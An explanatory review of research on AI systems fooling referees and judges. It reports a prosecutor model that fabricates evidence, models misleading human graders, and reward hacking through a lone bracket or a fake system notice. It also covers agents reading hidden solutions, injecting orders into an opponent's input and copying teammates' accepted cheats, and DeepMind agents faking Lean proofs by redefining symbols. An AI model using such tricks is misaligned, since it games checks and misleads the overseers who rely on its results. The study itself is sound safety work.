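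Simulated customers also never receive the product, so they can't return it or warn others. *RLHS* (2025) reports that in a human study set in a marketplace, people's satisfaction with models trained on immediate feedback dropped significantly once they saw how things had turned out. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications that a simulated audience can't detect.

### A prosecutor that invented evidence

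A later experiment measured fabrication more directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could identify claims that went beyond it. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in a juror model's stated probability of conviction over three exchanges.

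Before training, the larger of the two main models raised a sceptical juror's probability by an average of 0.37 from a starting point of 0.1. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings they had not trained on.

This prosecutor had no opponent, so a reward for persuading the audience was enough to produce the fabrications. But honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion.

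The models did not always recognise their own fabrications. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether claims they had invented were true, later versions were wrong more often than earlier ones about the same claims. Training a model to spot fabrications made it nearly perfect at that task but hardly changed how it argued. Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive technique more than halved the use of these techniques, but the model ended up much less persuasive than it did without the penalty.

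Some models make false claims in competition without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing commercial agents as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Nothing in the simulation was designed to provoke these emails. Agents were more likely to send them when their stock was low or after receiving one.

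### Human graders who accepted more wrong answers

The best-known evidence that training can make a model better at misleading people comes from an older paper by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used questions about long passages to test models trained with a common method, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model trains to score highly with the second. They also trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing two easy tests, which stood in for a human grader's quick check.

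The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives their false acceptance rates on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
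|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The trained reading models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

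Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems with the training. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained, so the model being trained could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could not check whether an answer was right.

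Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the original code had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

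*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They defended their design by saying that many companies shorten texts in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check it. That is a fair model of a badly informed judge, but the 2024 paper had presented its training as standard practice. Its human results still show that answers trained to sound right can mislead people, but they are weak evidence that training produces misleading answers when the judge can see the facts.

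### How far people can now be moved

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The models had no special training for the experiment. In the political studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model, and rated it again.

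Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and a model increased them by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage in the political conversations seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier studies that also attribute persuasiveness to factual detail, although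 they disagree about whether tailoring a message to its reader helps.

Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

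### When winning people over is the aim

A sale can count as referee manipulation even though a salesperson is supposed to persuade, because the player's aim is different from the referee's standard. A quiz contestant aims to win, but the judge is supposed to accept only correct answers. In a sale, the customer is the referee, and is usually trying to find a suitable product at a price worth paying. A pitch that helps the customer do this is good play, however persuasive it is.

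If a customer buys a watch case because the pitch falsely calls it waterproof, the seller has manipulated them, since they would have refused it had they known the truth. A false claim that didn't affect the choice is still a lie, but it didn't win the sale. The law makes a similar distinction. El and Zou point to the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which allows persuasion in trade but forbids deceptive practices.

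Accurate claims can also mislead. A seller might mention a phone's excellent camera and leave out that its battery lasts two hours. A customer who knew about the battery might choose differently, so the same test applies. The test is harder to apply to vague praise such as "high-quality materials", which many buyers expect and discount.

Elections are harder still, because voters may legitimately disagree about what makes a good candidate. El and Zou count populist language as misalignment because it can oversimplify issues, weaken trust in institutions and divide people. Those are objections to its effects on society. Inventing a statistic about a candidate's record to win a vote would be manipulation, but winning over a voter who knows the record and likes the slogan is not, because that voter has not made a mistake.

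On social media, a like may mean only that the reader enjoyed the post, in which case a funny post can earn it fairly. A post with an invented death toll does not fairly earn a like from a reader who wanted news, even if the reader never finds out that the number is false.

Trainers can't rely on the audience to make this distinction if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. A product has a limited number of real advantages, but a model can always invent more. Someone with access to the facts therefore has to check the claims separately from the sale, which the list of evidence made possible in the Old Bailey experiment.

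## When fooling the referee is the best strategy

If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a player has no reason to prefer true ones unless they are easier to produce. More generally, any kind of referee manipulation is a better strategy than honest play when it moves the verdict further for the same effort. Simple algebra shows when that is likely. The numbers in the examples below are made up for illustration.

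### Dividing effort between skill and influence

Suppose a player has one unit of effort to spend, such as a fixed amount of training. It spends a share s on skill and the remaining share, m, on influencing the referee. The referee then gives its performance a score:

score = a√s + b√m

The number a sets how strongly skill affects the score, and b does the same for influence. The square roots make returns diminish, so four times the effort has only twice the effect. The player with the higher score usually wins, though luck plays a part.

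At the best split, a little more effort would add the same amount to the score whether the player spent it on skill or on influence:

- a/(2√s) = b/(2√m)
- m/s = b²/a²
- m = b²/(a² + b²), because s + m = 1

The table shows the result when b is 1. Quality means √s, the part of the performance that the designers want, compared with that of an honest player, who spends everything on skill. The last column gives the honest player's chance of beating an opponent that uses the best split, if a lead of x in the score wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

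| Effect of skill (a) | Effort spent on influence | Quality | Honest player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 95% | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 45% | 35% |

As a player masters a task, further effort on skill brings less improvement, so a falls and the player shifts toward influencing the referee. This fits the Qwen experiment, where the model could already solve most of the problems. The value of a is also low when the player could still improve but the referee can't detect the improvement.

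The value of b is high when one trick works on every question, as one seems to have done with DeepMind's judge. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, training without an opponent went through the same stages faster, including hacking the judge.

When both players use the best split, their scores are equal and each wins half its games, just as two honest players would. When a is 1, the quality of their work falls by 29% while the referee's scores rise from 1 to 1.41, so neither the win rate nor the scores reveal the decline. If only one player returns to honest play, its chance of winning drops to 40%. The decline in quality hurts only the designers, because the players win as often as before.

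The exact percentages depend on the square roots, which make the first small effort at influence so effective that the model never predicts complete honesty. A real trick may need a lot of practice before it works at all, in which case a player might never start. With constant returns, the player would put all its effort into either influence or honest work, whichever had the stronger effect.

The reasoning resembles an older result in economics, which *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom and applies to AI. They showed that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. A teacher paid according to exam results, for example, may neglect whatever the exam leaves out. The teacher's extra effort at least goes into something the school wants, whereas effort spent on fooling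 a referee has no value to the designers.

### Sabotage and influence at work

Economists have also studied how people win promotions and contests without doing better work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) examines sabotage, in which workers harm a colleague's output because their own pay depends on outperforming that colleague. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) examines influence activities, in which employees waste time trying to sway a manager's decisions. Influence activities are closer to referee manipulation because they target the person who decides, while sabotage is more like the contorted robot that disrupted its opponent.

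Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of this research, write a contestant's expected payoff roughly as follows:

payoff = loser's prize + chance of winning × (winner's prize − loser's prize) − cost of effort and sabotage

Contestants keep sabotaging until more sabotage would cost them more than it gains. Suppose another hour of sabotage would raise the chance of winning by 2 percentage points. If the winner gets £1,000 more than the loser, the hour is worth £20, and someone who values an hour of their time at £15 will spend it. If the difference is only £500, the hour is worth £10 and they won't.

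Lazear therefore argued for narrower pay differences among workers who compete with one another. But narrower differences also make an hour of honest work less worthwhile. In the laboratory experiment *Sabotage in Tournaments*, bigger pay differences led to more effort and more sabotage.

Shrinking the prize is unlikely to help much in training. In the effort-split model, total effort is fixed, so a smaller prize leaves the best split unchanged. Shrinking every reward in a training run weakens the training signals for skill and influence by the same proportion.

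In the laboratory experiment, participants sabotaged one another less when the instructions openly called it "sabotage". Instructions failed in training, where DeepMind's critic became hostile even when told to be honest. People may dislike thinking of themselves as saboteurs, which would discourage them from sabotage. An instruction to a model doesn't change its reward unless the trainers penalize disobedience.

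Evidence from sport supports the link between low returns to skill and foul play. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which weaker contestants turn to sabotage because they gain less from productive effort, and data from German professional football fit its predictions. In world championship judo, lower-ranked fighters committed more of the fouls that hinder an opponent's attack. Ranking is only a rough measure of what a fighter could gain by playing fairly, so these studies support the general pattern but not the formula.

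Milgrom's remedy was to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organisation. A verdict between two almost equally good answers is such a decision. The trainers lose little if the judge picks the slightly worse answer, but the players' whole reward depends on the verdict.

### What a critic gains from false objections

In another experiment in the survey, contestants assessed one another's work and reported their rivals' performance as worse than it was, which weakened the incentive to work well. In a debate, a critic whose reward depends on rejections has the same incentive to understate the quality of the proposer's work. The strength of that incentive depends on how often the proposer is right.

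Let q be the share of proposals that are correct. An honest critic objects only to the wrong ones, and the judge upholds these objections at a rate d. A critic that attacks everything may lose some credibility, so the judge upholds its objections to wrong proposals at a lower rate, d′. But it also wins a share f of its attacks on correct proposals. If the judge accepts any proposal that the critic doesn't dispute, the critic's share of wins is:

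- honest critic: (1 − q)d
- critic that always attacks: (1 − q)d′ + qf

The table uses d = 0.9, d′ = 0.8 and f = 0.3.

| Correct proposals | Honest critic wins | Attacking critic wins | Right verdicts with honest critic | Right verdicts with attacking critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| 90% | 9% | 35% | 99% | 71% |

When the proposer improves from 50% to 90%, the honest critic loses four-fifths of its wins because it has fewer errors to find. The attacking critic loses much less, and its advantage grows from 10 percentage points to 26. Attacking everything pays when the wins from false objections outnumber the wins lost through reduced credibility:

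qf > (1 − q)(d − d′)

When half the proposals are correct, this happens once more than 10% of false objections succeed. When 90% are correct, it happens once more than 1.1% succeed. A judge strict enough to keep the critic honest at the start of training may therefore be far too lenient later, even if the judge hasn't changed. The critics in both debate experiments became more hostile as training went on, though this may be partly because practice made their false objections more convincing.

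The loss of credibility may also be smaller than the example assumes. A newspaper's readers can learn to ignore a reviewer who condemns every book, but the judges in these experiments did not learn from earlier debates, so they could not notice that a critic objected every time. If the critic loses no credibility, so that d′ equals d, always objecting is the better strategy whenever false objections sometimes succeed.

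The proposer still gains by being correct, as it did in the Qwen experiment. Against the attacking critic in the example, correct proposals win 70% of debates and wrong ones win 20%.

### When an opponent acts as a check

An opponent can also make manipulation less profitable, but only if it can expose the trick, gains by exposing it, and can convince the judge.

Suppose the opponent can expose a trick 90% of the time, and the judge believes the opponent in 90% of those cases. The trick then survives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time. In the effort-split model with a and b both at 1, this cuts b to 0.19, and the best share of effort to put into influence falls from 50% to 3.5%. If the judge believes the opponent in only 30% of those cases, the trick survives 73% of the time and the share is 35%. If the opponent gains nothing by exposing the trick, the share stays at 50%.

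In many contests, opponents can't expose each other's deception. Chatbots on Arena compete for the same vote but never see each other's answers. The models that El and Zou trained to write sales pitches didn't see each other's pitches either, so if one invented a selling point, the other couldn't challenge it. This kind of competition raises the reward for pleasing the audience without adding any scrutiny. Obfuscated arguments pose a different problem, because the honest debater sees the whole argument but can't find the false step.

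An opponent also needs a reason to expose a trick. Southampton's helpers in the prisoner's dilemma tournament played against their leader, but they were designed to make it win. In a constant-sum game, exposing a trick always benefits the opponent, who gains whatever the cheat loses. However, a false accusation benefits the opponent just as much if the judge believes it.

Business rivals have both kinds of opportunity. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe advertisements in which the soup maker Progresso said that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavour enhancer MSG. Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4–5%. In the 1890s, the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. Both methods took sales from a competitor, but the advertisements gave customers a fact they could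 use. Chowdhury and Gürtler also point out that exposing a politician's lies can count as sabotage and still benefit society, because it informs voters and discourages lying.

Finally, the judge must believe true accusations more readily than false ones. A judge that believed every accusation would expose every cheat, but it would also convict every honest player. Trusting accusations too little can be just as harmful, and it may be one reason DeepMind's critic was slow to learn how to lead the judge to the right verdict.

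### Why rival parties should reveal the truth

People hoped that competition would bring out the truth long before AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this idea for people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. In models of this kind, the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them.

For example, a seller whose product has a certified grade from 1 to 5 can show the certificate or hide it, but can't forge one. A sceptical buyer assumes a hidden grade is a bad one, so sellers with a 5 show theirs. A hidden grade can then be at most 4, so sellers with a 4 show theirs too, and so on down the scale. The buyer learns the grade without any competition. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, including about what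 the parties want.

A naive buyer might assume that a hidden grade is average and overpay for a product with a grade of 1. Competition doesn't always prevent this. Two phone makers whose batteries both fail after a year have the same reason to keep quiet about batteries. But a rival who gains whenever the sale falls through would show the buyer the bad certificate. Milgrom and Roberts found that strongly opposed interests can make up for a decision maker's lack of knowledge and sophistication. Their result is encouraging for debate, where the players' interests are completely opposed.

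Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied parties that choose what information to provide, for example by deciding which tests to run. They found that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed. They also identified a condition under which rivals always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each party must be able to add to whatever the others reveal. No party can take information away, because the decision maker can always ignore a useless message.

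*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends this approach to a user who consults several AI models, none of which shares the user's aims. Competition can still help if the user's interests are approximately a weighted mix of the models' interests. For example, if one shopping assistant optimises only for price and another only for durability, a user who cares about both meets this condition. A judge in a debate doesn't meet it, because the proposer always prefers acceptance, the critic always prefers rejection, and no fixed mix of those preferences favours accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Any benefit from debate therefore has to come from the players exposing each other's errors.

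### What changes when the judge can be fooled

The certificate argument fails if the seller can forge a certificate that the buyer can't tell from a real one. Language models can easily invent quotations, figures and calculations. The critic facing DeepMind's weakened judge did this regularly, and the judge often believed the fabrications. Opposed interests then don't guarantee that the judge learns the truth, because the rival can also answer with a forgery.

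The theories of persuasion also assume that the judge draws the right conclusion from what it hears. Suppose 90% of proposals are correct and the critic objects to all of them. The objection is equally likely whether the proposal is right or wrong, so it tells the judge nothing. A judge that reasons correctly still puts the chance that the proposal is correct at 90% and accepts it. But suppose the judge mistakenly thinks such objections are ten times as likely when a proposal is wrong:

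- odds before the objection: 9 to 1 in favour of the proposal
- odds after the objection: 9 to 10
- chance that the proposal is correct: 9/19 = 47%

This judge would reject every other proposal for the same reason it rejects this one. With a judge like this, a player can take information away. In the Qwen experiment, the share of correct verdicts fell as the critic learned to attack, although the critic could not hide the solution from the judge.

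Telling the judge about the players' interests does not fully solve this. Kenton and colleagues' standard instructions told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. Critics that could write 150 words still occasionally dominated the game. The warning gave the judge the information that Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated decision maker needs, but the judge could not always use it to tell real flaws from invented ones.

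Some economic theory does allow for lying. In Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, the law sets a person's fine according to the evidence they present, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how they behaved. Someone who paid for repairs, for example, can easily produce the receipt, while someone who didn't has to forge one. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice, even when it is available. Fakeable evidence can still deter bad behaviour if faking it costs enough.

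By this standard, a judge is good enough if fooling it is harder than doing the work. The debate about prime numbers has this property because only a player with a false total has to keep defending false counts. Obfuscated arguments remove this property because the false step stays hidden.

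## Which manipulations players discover and copy

The effort-split model assumes that a player already knows how to influence the referee and only has to choose how much effort to spend on it. An AI in training must first discover how. Training can only reinforce what the AI already does occasionally, so it can't reinforce a loophole the AI never tries, even if the referee would readily accept it. AIs that can see each other's work can also copy tricks that others have found.

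### Predicting the first loophole

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict before training which of a judge's weaknesses a model would exploit first. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, without an opponent. A model judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone opening bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers studied 14 such patterns.

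They reasoned that a pattern's chances depend on how often the model produces it and how often the judge accepts it. They called the product of the two its exposure. The model wrote 256 answers in each training step, so the expected number of rewarded uses per step is:

exposure per step = 256 × share of answers using the pattern × false acceptance rate

Without extra training, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns, so that they could control how often each pattern appeared. The table shows two runs with the same judge.

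| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | False acceptance rate | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Vague appeal to theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Vague appeal to theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In run A, the model first exploited the claim about algorithms, although the judge accepted the appeal to theorems more readily. In run B, it first exploited the appeal to theorems, although it initially wrote the fake notice more often.

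The model began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The false acceptance rate alone would have predicted this pattern in six runs, and the model's initial habits alone would have predicted it in two. The model never began to exploit a pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 rewarded uses per step.

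Three of the main runs used a model without planted patterns, and it learned none of the tricks. In a further check, the researchers paired such a model with a judge that accepted a lone opening bracket on 63% of problems, but the model never learned to exploit this. Over 300 steps, only five of the model's 76,800 answers fell into any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all five, the model's exposure would have been less than a hundredth of the lowest level that led to exploitation.

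By contrast, the 1997 noughts and crosses network happened to have exponential outputs, which made distant moves easy for evolution to find.

Exposure also helps explain Huang and colleagues' finding that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still be easy to fool in training. Lyu and colleagues compared two of the judges from that study. The more accurate one was right on 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers and the other on 93.3%, giving correct and wrong answers equal weight. But on hard problems, the model learned to fool the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket nearly five times as often, and an accuracy test on ordinary answers rarely includes one.

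### Why hard problems favour loopholes

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on problems that the model seldom solved. On easier problems the judges accepted the patterns just as often, but the reward taught the model less. The training algorithm compared eight answers to the same problem. If q is the share of the eight that the judge accepts, each accepted answer gets a weight of:

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

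A trick that produces the only accepted answer has a weight of 2.5. If the judge also accepts five others, the weight falls to 0.5. A trick therefore influences the model more on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

Once the first successful pattern appears in most answers, another can spread only if the judge accepts the new one even more often. In three of six additional runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by the end. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, the model began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

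These results come from one small model and from patterns the researchers had planted, so they are weak evidence of how a larger model might invent a trick of its own. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) also found that the starting rate of cheating doesn't determine when cheating takes over. In its 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach cheating in half their answers, and identical set-ups gave different results.

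Cheating took over sooner when the model sampled more answers per problem, as one would expect if it has to find the trick by chance first. It also tended to take over sooner when easy problems came first, perhaps because the hard ones then came together late in training, when correct answers were scarce. With four problem orders that Deng and colleagues designed and selected using a simulation, the models trained for almost twice as long before cheating took over.

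### Shortcuts planted in text games

An AI agent that can open files and run commands can look for tricks instead of having to find them by chance. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built a test of this called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. They gave the player access to a simulated computer while it played text versions of games such as Wordle, in which the player has a few attempts to guess a hidden word. In some games, one of the computer's files contained the solution. In others, the game's code had a deliberate bug, such as one that let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A program recorded each use of a shortcut, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour to detect it.

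Using the bug is a clear case of referee manipulation because the rules program accepts an illegal move. Twelve models each played series of three games. On average, they exploited a bug in 34.8% of the series where there was one and read a hidden solution in 12.7%.

Most models cheated more as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. The same happened in the training experiment, but the cause must be different here because these models were not learning from rewards. In one published example, a model with only two guesses read the game's code, found that the code filled in missing letters from the secret word, and planned to submit a single letter.

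Models read the solution less often when the researchers put it deeper in the folders or encrypted it. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read it when the instructions gave its location and never when they had to find it themselves.

Roth and colleagues tested whether cheating recurs by having three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models often played several games before they first read the solution. Once they had, they almost always read it in later games too.

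Explicitly forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour reduced cheating but did not stop it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less when told this. The standard instructions for the twelve-model comparison told players about the files but not which ones were off limits, so some of the reading may have been out of curiosity.

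The two-player games included Battleship, auctions and negotiations. Players could read the opponent's private instructions in one file and, by writing in another, add text to what the opponent saw on its next turn. On average, models read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of series and edited what it saw in 3.8%, but the rates varied widely by model. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of series, while five of the twelve models used neither file. Gemini 3.1 Pro made edits in 31.4% of series, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 3.8% average.

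Both of these shortcuts target the opponent, not the referee. In a game about splitting two dollars, Gemini read that its opponent needed only 50 cents and demanded the other $1.50. In another game, it planned to insert an order telling the opponent to accept any offer, even nothing. The program that scored the deal would have recorded it correctly in either case. The two-player results show how readily models seek an advantage outside the game, but they don't measure referee manipulation.

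### Debaters who were told the loser would be removed

Models adopt some tactics without any search, as soon as someone tells them to compete. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 work on the same task over several rounds, each reading the others' proposals. In the competitive version, they told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". The experiment involved no training, so any change in behavior came from the instructions.

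Another model rated the proposals for exaggerated self-praise, personal attacks, inflammatory language and flattery. On persuasive essays, the average rating rose from 0.27 to 1.18 under competition, mostly because of the first three, and a factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The effect was smaller on search questions with definite answers, where the rating rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and the share of correct answers fell from 24% to 20%. The instructions introduced the contest and the threat together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

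Feedback from a judge changed which tactics the models used:

- A fair judge, which scored each proposal on its merits after every round, cut the rating for essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factual accuracy to 0.36. But on the search questions, the share of correct answers halved, from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.
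- A biased judge, which praised one model whatever it wrote, led to much more flattery but fewer personal attacks.
- Voting by the models themselves also reduced the competitive behaviour overall. In later rounds, however, they more often condemned a rival to save themselves.

The experiment does not show that these tactics win. Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory language of the four models under competition, yet it won only 4% of the essay debates when the models voted one another out. Training would keep such a habit only if a judge rewarded it. But when models use a tactic as soon as the contest begins, the judge's reward is the only condition still missing.

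### Cheating copied from teammates

Three studies from 2026 show how a trick spreads once someone has found it, though they involved agents that could see other agents' work, not players in a contest. Players in contests can copy tricks in other ways. In self-play, the model can use whatever it learns on one side when it plays the other. In tournaments, players can study published games, as Pelrine did to learn the cyclic attack on KataGo.

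In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. Most of the 17 experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

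A visible cheat shows an agent how to pass the test, and a label marking it as accepted suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by keeping the cheat the same and changing only the record. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. Permission also increased cheating when agents saw no example. Of 68 agents told only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this.

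After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. The habit largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The conversation had not changed the models themselves, whereas a reward in training would have.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to cheat an automatic checker, then showed the resulting code to other models working on different tasks. After ten examples, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A second, cruder trick, which looked less like ordinary testing code, appeared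 in only 18.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions. A model's resistance to one trick is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in the proof-checking language Lean. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents were instructed to collaborate and told that the system would detect any cheating. The system placed every accepted proof in a library that all the agents could read.

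After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately. Then one of them found that the grader did not stop it from changing what the symbols in a problem meant, which could make an unproved statement trivially true. Other agents found the false proofs in the library and worked out the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

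Nine per cent of the agents cheated without hesitation, and another 5% cheated after first refusing. One of the latter concluded that the warning was a bluff because others had cheated without being punished. The project was collaborative, but each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit a proof, so honest agents were also losing problems to cheaters. Most agents (62%) never noticed the cheating.

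The remaining 24% objected. One checked that the flaw was real, declined to use it, warned the others and filed a bug report. Some demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. The Next Web reports that these complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run.

The objections may have had less effect because they came late. In one of Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted. In the DeepMind project, the grader had approved the false proofs and they were in the library before anyone could object.

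## Judge designs that reduce or remove the incentive

Once a grader has accepted a trick, other players copy it, so it is better to limit how much tricks can raise a score than to ban each one after it appears. Most of the designs below only reduce the incentive to manipulate. In the effort-split model, they lower b, the effect of influence on the score, so the player shifts some effort back to honest work. A few designs remove the incentive, so a player can't expect to gain from fooling the referee even with the best trick available. These designs usually need a source of truth that the players can't influence.

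### Checking facts instead of asking a judge

A player can't persuade a program that compares numbers, runs code or checks a formal proof. Critics in DeepMind's debates won by using capital letters and invented quotations, which would have had no effect on a program checking answers against a key. But such programs work only where the result is checkable, and they sometimes reject correct work in an unfamiliar form. Players also still have a reason to attack the checker. DeepMind's agents did this when they got false proofs past a Lean grader by changing what the symbols meant.

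Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives a detailed account of such attacks. For several months, Wahi ran programs that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of AI systems for reviewing contracts and rating code. Each new version competed with the previous one for a higher score. The scores came from a mixture of model judges and fixed rules, and the search for higher scores exploited flaws in both:

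- Agents that could open files found saved answers from earlier runs and copied them. They passed all 47 tests in a set on contracts, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files.
- One rewrite deleted a judge's entire scoring guide. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's replies any more, so it entered 3 out of 5 for everything. This was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken version.
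- A faulty program had labelled some defective contracts as compliant. To match those labels, the system removed correct tax rules from an agent's instructions.
- Another rewrite made an agent fill its explanations with terms that the model judge favoured. The judge's approval rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

A better judge would have prevented only the last of these. Wahi took away file access, separated the program that proposes changes from the one that applies them, and added fixed checks that override a model reviewer. The checks limit the number of edits, look for commands to open files, and confirm that the output format hasn't changed. The system then tests each change and reverses it if the pass rate falls.

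Over about fifty rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed both the fixed checks and the model reviewer but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reviewing a change was therefore a poor substitute for testing it. However, testing used far more tokens, about 45 million in one run, compared with about 15,000 for writing and reviewing a change.

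For free-form contract work, however, a model judge decided whether an agent passed each test. The fixed checks protected the process around that judge, but a change that fooled the judge could still raise the pass rate.

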